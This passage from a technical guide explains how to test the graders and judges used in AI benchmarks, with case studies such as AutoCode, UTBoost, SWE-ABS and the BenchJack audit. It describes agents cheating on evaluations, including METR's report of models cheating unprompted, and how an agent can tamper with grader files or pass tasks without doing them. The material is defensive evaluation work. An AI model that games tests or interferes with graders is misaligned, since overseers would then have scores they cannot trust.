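The same candidates can help a designer decide which of several graders to use. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, do this in a system that uses a language model to prepare programming-contest problems. Contests use a program called a checker to decide whether a contestant's output is right. The system produces one as follows:

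1. The model writes 40 test cases. Each has an input, a plausible output that may contain mistakes, the correct output and the expected verdict.
2. The model writes three different checkers.
3. The system runs all three on the 40 cases and keeps the one that gives the most expected verdicts.

Another program, the validator, rejects inputs that break the problem's rules, and the system chooses it in the same way. The 40 test cases are 10 legal inputs and 30 almost legal ones that the validator should reject. A validator that rejected everything would get 30 of the 40 right, a seemingly respectable total. Counting correct acceptances and correct rejections separately would expose the flaw, because the validator would get 0 of the 10 legal inputs right and all 30 of the others.

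For problems in which the grader exchanges messages with the contestant's program, Zhou and colleagues count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately. The model creates faulty versions of the reference solution by making small changes, such as replacing < with ≤. The system ranks graders first by whether they accept the reference solution, then by how many faulty versions they reject. A grader that accepts everything therefore ranks below any grader that accepts the reference solution and rejects at least one faulty version.

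Choosing the best of three doesn't guarantee a good grader, since all three may be poor. The model writes both the test cases and the checkers, so if it misunderstands the problem, a wrong checker may pass those cases. On 720 recent contest problems, the finished test data matched the official verdict on 98.7% of submissions and accepted 1.3% of the wrong ones. These figures measure the whole system, including the test inputs it generates, not just how it selects checkers.

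When a model writes the grader, the designer can also use the prompt to forbid the worst faults. *Veritas* tells the model never to write a grader that always passes or always fails, and never to hide a failed check by catching the error. The system then tests the new grader, which on some benchmarks includes running it on a task that nobody has started. If the grader passes that task, the model gets one chance to rewrite the grader.

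On 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, graders written under these rules rejected the no-op 97% of the time, compared with 64% to 94% for graders from seven systems without the rules. This comparison counts a missing verdict as wrong, and some of the seven systems often failed to deliver a working grader, so the rules explain only part of the difference. If the rewritten grader also fails the trial, the system that applies the rules uses the original anyway. A designer who intends to rely on the grader should instead leave the task out until some version of the grader rejects the no-op and accepts a reference solution.

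### Keeping the tests

After the repairs, the candidates and their expected verdicts should be stored in the same repository as the grader, so a program can run them after every change to it. Wang and colleagues likewise tell designers to include adversarial cases in the scorer's tests. The emptied customer database from the example should stay in the set permanently, because a later developer might simplify the grader and bring the fault back.

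A grader can change without anyone editing it. A different version of Python can reverse the verdict on a null candidate, as the change to `unittest` did, and a provider may replace a judging model without changing its name. The tester should therefore save the versions of the grader, prompt, model and main software packages with each set of results, and rerun the tests on a schedule as well as after known changes. When a judge's model or prompt changes, the old bound no longer applies and the count of trials restarts at zero.

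A tester should hold back a few trivial candidates, such as a constant answer or a kind of blank not used in the repairs, and test the grader on them only after repairing it. Otherwise, the repaired grader may reject only the kinds of output that guided the repair, as Bhardwaj and colleagues found. If the grader accepts a held-back candidate, the tester adds it to the regular set and makes new ones to hold back for the next round.

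## What can a grader that rejects every trivial output still get wrong?

A grader can reject every trivial output and still be useless, for example because it returns "fail" for everything.

### Graders that reject too much

Judging models can come close to this when most of the outputs they learn from are wrong. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a judge called Arbiter to decide whether a program solves a competitive-programming problem. Of the 20,000 training programs, 85% were wrong. In a trial run that rewarded the judge only for correct verdicts, the reward rose, but accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The judge also almost stopped running the programs before judging them, and its average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to less than one.

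Some test sets can't detect whether a judge wrongly rejects correct programs. In the part of UOJ-Bench that tests judges on faulty code, all 1,525 programs are wrong, so a judge that rejects everything scores 100%. Deng and colleagues therefore built their own set of 900 programs, with one correct program for every two wrong ones. A judge that rejects everything scores about 67% on this set, and two models that judged the programs without tools, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B, scored only about 65%. Balanced accuracy makes such results easier to interpret, because a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50% whatever the mix of correct and wrong programs.

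Making a judge stricter has a price. Deng and colleagues tried a penalty for accepting wrong programs and compared two versions of the judge on 630 hard cases:

| | Wrong programs accepted (of 420) | Correct programs accepted (of 210) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 46 | 161 |
| With the penalty | 31 | 132 |

The reported rates imply that the stricter judge rejected 15 more wrong programs but also 29 more correct ones. A tester who looked only at false acceptances would call this an improvement. Deng and colleagues left the penalty out of the final version.

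A grader can also start rejecting correct work long after its designer has tested it. OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software, has 46 tasks in the Chrome browser, and the graders for many of them look for particular elements on live web pages. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks, and they estimate that this lowered the UI-TARS agent's score by 28 percentage points. That estimate looks like an upper limit, because 13 is 28% of 46, so the agent would have to have passed every broken task. A do-nothing agent would probably fail these tasks both before and after the websites changed, so only a fresh run of the reference solutions would reveal the problem.

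### Special rules for empty answers

A developer who learns that a grader accepts empty answers may add a line that rejects them. Here is the citation grader from earlier with such a line:

```python
def grade(summary):
    if summary == "": return False
    return all(exists(c) for c in extract_citations(summary))
```

A single space and "N/A" both pass, because neither is equal to the empty string and neither contains citations. The developer could use Python's `strip()`, which removes spaces and line breaks from both ends of a text, before checking whether anything is left. That would catch the single space but not "N/A" or a zero-width space, an invisible character that `strip()` doesn't remove.

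| Candidate | No rule | Rule for `""` | Rule after `strip()` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string | pass | fail | fail |
| Single space | pass | pass | fail |
| Zero-width space | pass | pass | pass |
| "N/A" | pass | pass | pass |

The grader accepts any text without citations, and the rule rejects only the empty response. An agent that gives empty responses, which Wang and colleagues tell designers to run on every task, would now score zero, so the most obvious test would no longer reveal the fault. A better repair is to check for works that the summary must cite, which needs no special rule.

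There seems to be no published count of how often developers add rules to reject specific blank answers. But a rule that rejects one kind of blank answer wouldn't catch the other answers with no content that LLM judges have accepted.

Rejecting empty answers early can still be sensible, because it saves calls to an LLM judge and a developer can't correct the judge's mistakes with a one-line edit. To check whether the rule masks a flaw in the rest of the grader, the tester can switch the rule off and rerun the null candidates. If the grader then accepts them, the tester should also try nearly empty answers, such as a line break, "N/A", "none" and a JSON object whose fields are all empty. The rule also needs an exception wherever an empty answer is correct.

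### Wrong work that looks right

SWE-bench's tests reject unchanged code almost by definition, but they often accept an incomplete repair. One task concerns a plotting library whose curve-fitting function should ignore missing data. If the x values are 1, missing and 3, and the y values are 2, 4 and 6, a correct repair drops the second point. One agent's repair dropped missing values from each list separately, which left two x values and three y values and caused an error because the lengths differed. The repair passed because x and y were always missing together in the benchmark's test.

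In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found this case by generating more tests. GPT-4o chose where in each project to add tests and wrote them. The researchers then ran the new tests on the official repair and on every agent's repair that had passed the old tests. Where the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the old tests had been too weak. They did this for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of similar tasks.

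| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 300 | 500 |
| Tasks on which incorrect repairs had passed | 23 (7.7%) | 26 (5.2%) |
| Repairs on those tasks that the new tests exposed | 170 of 599 | 92 of 584 |
| Leaderboard entries whose rank changed | 18 of 44 (40.9%) | 11 of 45 (24.4%) |

The ranks changed because the researchers added tests and repaired the program that reads test results from SWE-bench's logs, which had misread test names that ran over two lines. On Verified, that repair alone exposed 79 incorrect patches, nearly as many as the new tests did. The scores were also close, so the ranks changed easily. The top two agents on Verified had 55.0% and 54.2% before the corrections, and both had 53.6% afterward.

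The 5.2% turned out to be far too low. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, describe a more aggressive method with the same lead researcher. It has two stages, both using GPT-5:

1. The model writes new tests from the bug report, the official repair and the existing tests. A separate program finds the lines of code that affect the repair or depend on it, and the model adds tests for any that no test runs.
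2. The model writes altered versions of the official repair that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version is really wrong. If it is wrong and passes the new tests, the model writes a test that rejects it. If it is correct and fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

The second stage therefore looks for false rejections as well as false acceptances. On Verified, the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 repairs that had passed (19.78%). The rejected repairs came from the top 30 agents and affected 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first to fifth place. UTBoost's tests, run on the same newer repairs, rejected 105, on 10 tasks.

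Strengthening tests can make them too strict. When Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand, they found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required some detail of the official repair that a correct alternative might lack. They corrected those tests before calculating the figures above. Excluding the 53 tasks gives a safer estimate of 1,683 rejected repairs, about 15%, though this may still include debatable cases. For example, one new test passes a number as a database password. The official repair converts the password to text, but the bug report, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention non-text passwords. Still, Ma and colleagues looked for differences in behaviour from the official repairs and found an even larger share of doubtful passes.

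Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. SWE-bench Pro is harder than Verified, and the best agent scored 45.89% on the full benchmark. On 150 of its tasks, the same method lowered scores by 16.46 points on average, compared with 14.56 on Verified.

KernelBench tests programs for graphics processors by comparing them with correct programs on random inputs. It missed wrong programs because it varied the numbers in each input but not the input's shape or layout in memory. A table and its transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped) can share the same stored numbers, read in a different order. A program that always reads them in the stored order handles the table correctly but not the transpose, so a test without transposed inputs won't catch the error.

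Zhu and colleagues took three generated programs for each task in KernelBench's first level and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws and write tests that would expose them. They checked these tests by hand, then ran them on all the programs that an earlier system had produced for the benchmark. The tests revealed the overestimate of 31 percentage points mentioned earlier. Because all the programs came from one system, another model's score could be off by a different amount. The original verdict may also have been right for any users who need a program to work only for the shape given in the task.

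LLM judges also miss plausible errors. An agent on WebArena was asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. It answered 45 minutes plus 8, or 53 in total, and the judge accepted this even though the reference answer was 63 minutes. One remedy is to make the judge support its verdict with evidence that a program can check. When Arbiter rejects a program, it must supply an input on which the program should fail. A separate system then checks that the input obeys the problem's rules and that the program fails on it. In training, three-quarters of the reward for a correct rejection depended on passing these checks.

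Training raised the share of wrong programs for which Arbiter's underlying model found a working counterexample from 40.61% to 62.67%. The harder part of UOJ-Bench is more relevant here, because its 1,046 programs had all passed a contest site's standard tests before another user found a fault. Arbiter found counterexamples for 51% of them, and Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model, did so for 67% without using tools.

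A working counterexample proves that a program is wrong, so requiring one protects against false rejections. But the judge needs no evidence to accept a program, and failing to find a counterexample doesn't show that the program is correct, as Deng and colleagues also point out. Reducing false acceptances requires a better search, and even Claude Opus 4.8 missed counterexamples for a third of the hard programs.

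### Graders that an agent can influence

A grader can also give wrong results because the agent interferes with it. Many benchmarks run both on the same machine or let the grader rely on files that the agent can change. A null test can't find this problem because a do-nothing agent never touches those files.

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published BenchJack, a system for auditing benchmarks. It directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark produces its scores, list the flaws, and write a program that gets the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program has to run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks were too varied for one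 method to work on all of them. This audit is separate from the team's April 2026 post, which covered eight benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified was one of the nine, although its graders had rejected unchanged code on nearly every task in the *Veritas* tests. So a tester can learn almost nothing about this kind of fault from nearly perfect results with null candidates.

The audit shows that cheating is possible but doesn't measure how often agents do it. Wang and colleagues cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that two models from 2025, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cheated without being told to in more than 30% of evaluation runs. Cheating at that rate is enough to distort a score.

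After a second coding agent patched each benchmark, the original attack failed almost everywhere, but BenchJack often found a new way to cheat when it audited the patched versions. Only four patches more than halved the share of tasks it could cheat on, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. A developer who reran only the original attack would have thought both were fixed.

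Patching worked well on four benchmarks, AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After Wang and colleagues audited and patched them in three rounds, the share of tasks open to cheating was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. They attribute the difference from the other benchmarks to design, since these four kept the agent and the grader well apart, scored outputs by fixed rules and read them in a strict format. A patch to the code can't separate an agent and a grader that run in the same process.

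A result of zero means that BenchJack found nothing more, but a stronger auditor might. It also doesn't show that the grader still accepts correct work, since a patched grader that rejected everything would get the same result. The reference solutions therefore have to go through the grader again after each round.

The main remedy is to run the grader outside the agent's environment, on a copy of the agent's work. The tester can then list every file and program the grader relies on and carefully check permissions to confirm that the agent can't change any of them, without attempting an attack.

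### Graders that check the wrong requirement

A grader can be isolated, strict and consistent, and still check something other than what the task asks for. For example, CVE-Bench's grader searched a database log for the word `SLEEP` instead of checking that the database had paused.

Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. A do-nothing agent scores 0% on BIRD, the database-query benchmark, but Zhu and colleagues report that in a sample of about 500 tasks, 11.65% of the reference queries were incorrect. On those tasks, the grader can reject a correct query and accept one that repeats the reference's mistake. Running the reference solution through the grader wouldn't reveal these errors, because it always matches itself.

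In other cases the grader leaves out a requirement. OSWorld's graders check the part of the computer that the task is about, so an agent could complete the task, do something harmful elsewhere and still pass. A null test is especially bad at finding this omission, because the agent takes no actions that could cause harm.

To find requirements that the grader doesn't check, someone who didn't write it starts from the task's instructions and lists every requirement, including unstated ones such as leaving other files alone. For each requirement, the tester makes a candidate that breaks only that one. In the office example from earlier, such a candidate would remove the duplicate customer record but also change another customer's address. If the grader accepts the candidate, it isn't checking that requirement. This method won't expose a wrong reference answer. To catch that, someone has to work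 out the answer again without seeing the first one.

### Whether null tests are worth running

One objection to null tests is that they are too weak to be useful, because capable models seldom return nothing and a grader's worst faults may only show up with better outputs. SWE-bench Verified supports this objection. Its graders did well on unchanged code, yet the later audits found hundreds of incorrect repairs and a way to pass nearly every task without doing it. More null tests would add almost nothing there, because the benchmark's designers already required some tests to fail on the original code.

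Most benchmarks have no such requirement, and null tests have found serious defects in some of them, including τ-bench and WebArena. UTBoost and SWE-ABS couldn't have found those defects, because they work by adding tests to code. Empty outputs also aren't always rare, and training can make them more common if the grader rewards them.

A null test also takes much less money and labor than UTBoost or SWE-ABS, because a do-nothing agent makes no model calls and leaves much less to review. UTBoost cost about $1.60 per task in model calls, and it also took 300 hours of computing and the time of two reviewers. SWE-ABS cost $4.98 for each task it strengthened, or about $1,250 in total, and someone then had to inspect the new tests for all 500 tasks. Those sums are modest for a major benchmark, but a small team with a private set of tasks may not have the people to do the review.

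It makes sense to run the null test first and then put the remaining effort into testing nearly correct outputs. When Yu and colleagues sorted 100 of the repairs that SWE-ABS had rejected, 47 contained faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. A tester can imitate the second kind by taking a reference solution and removing the code that handles one unusual input.
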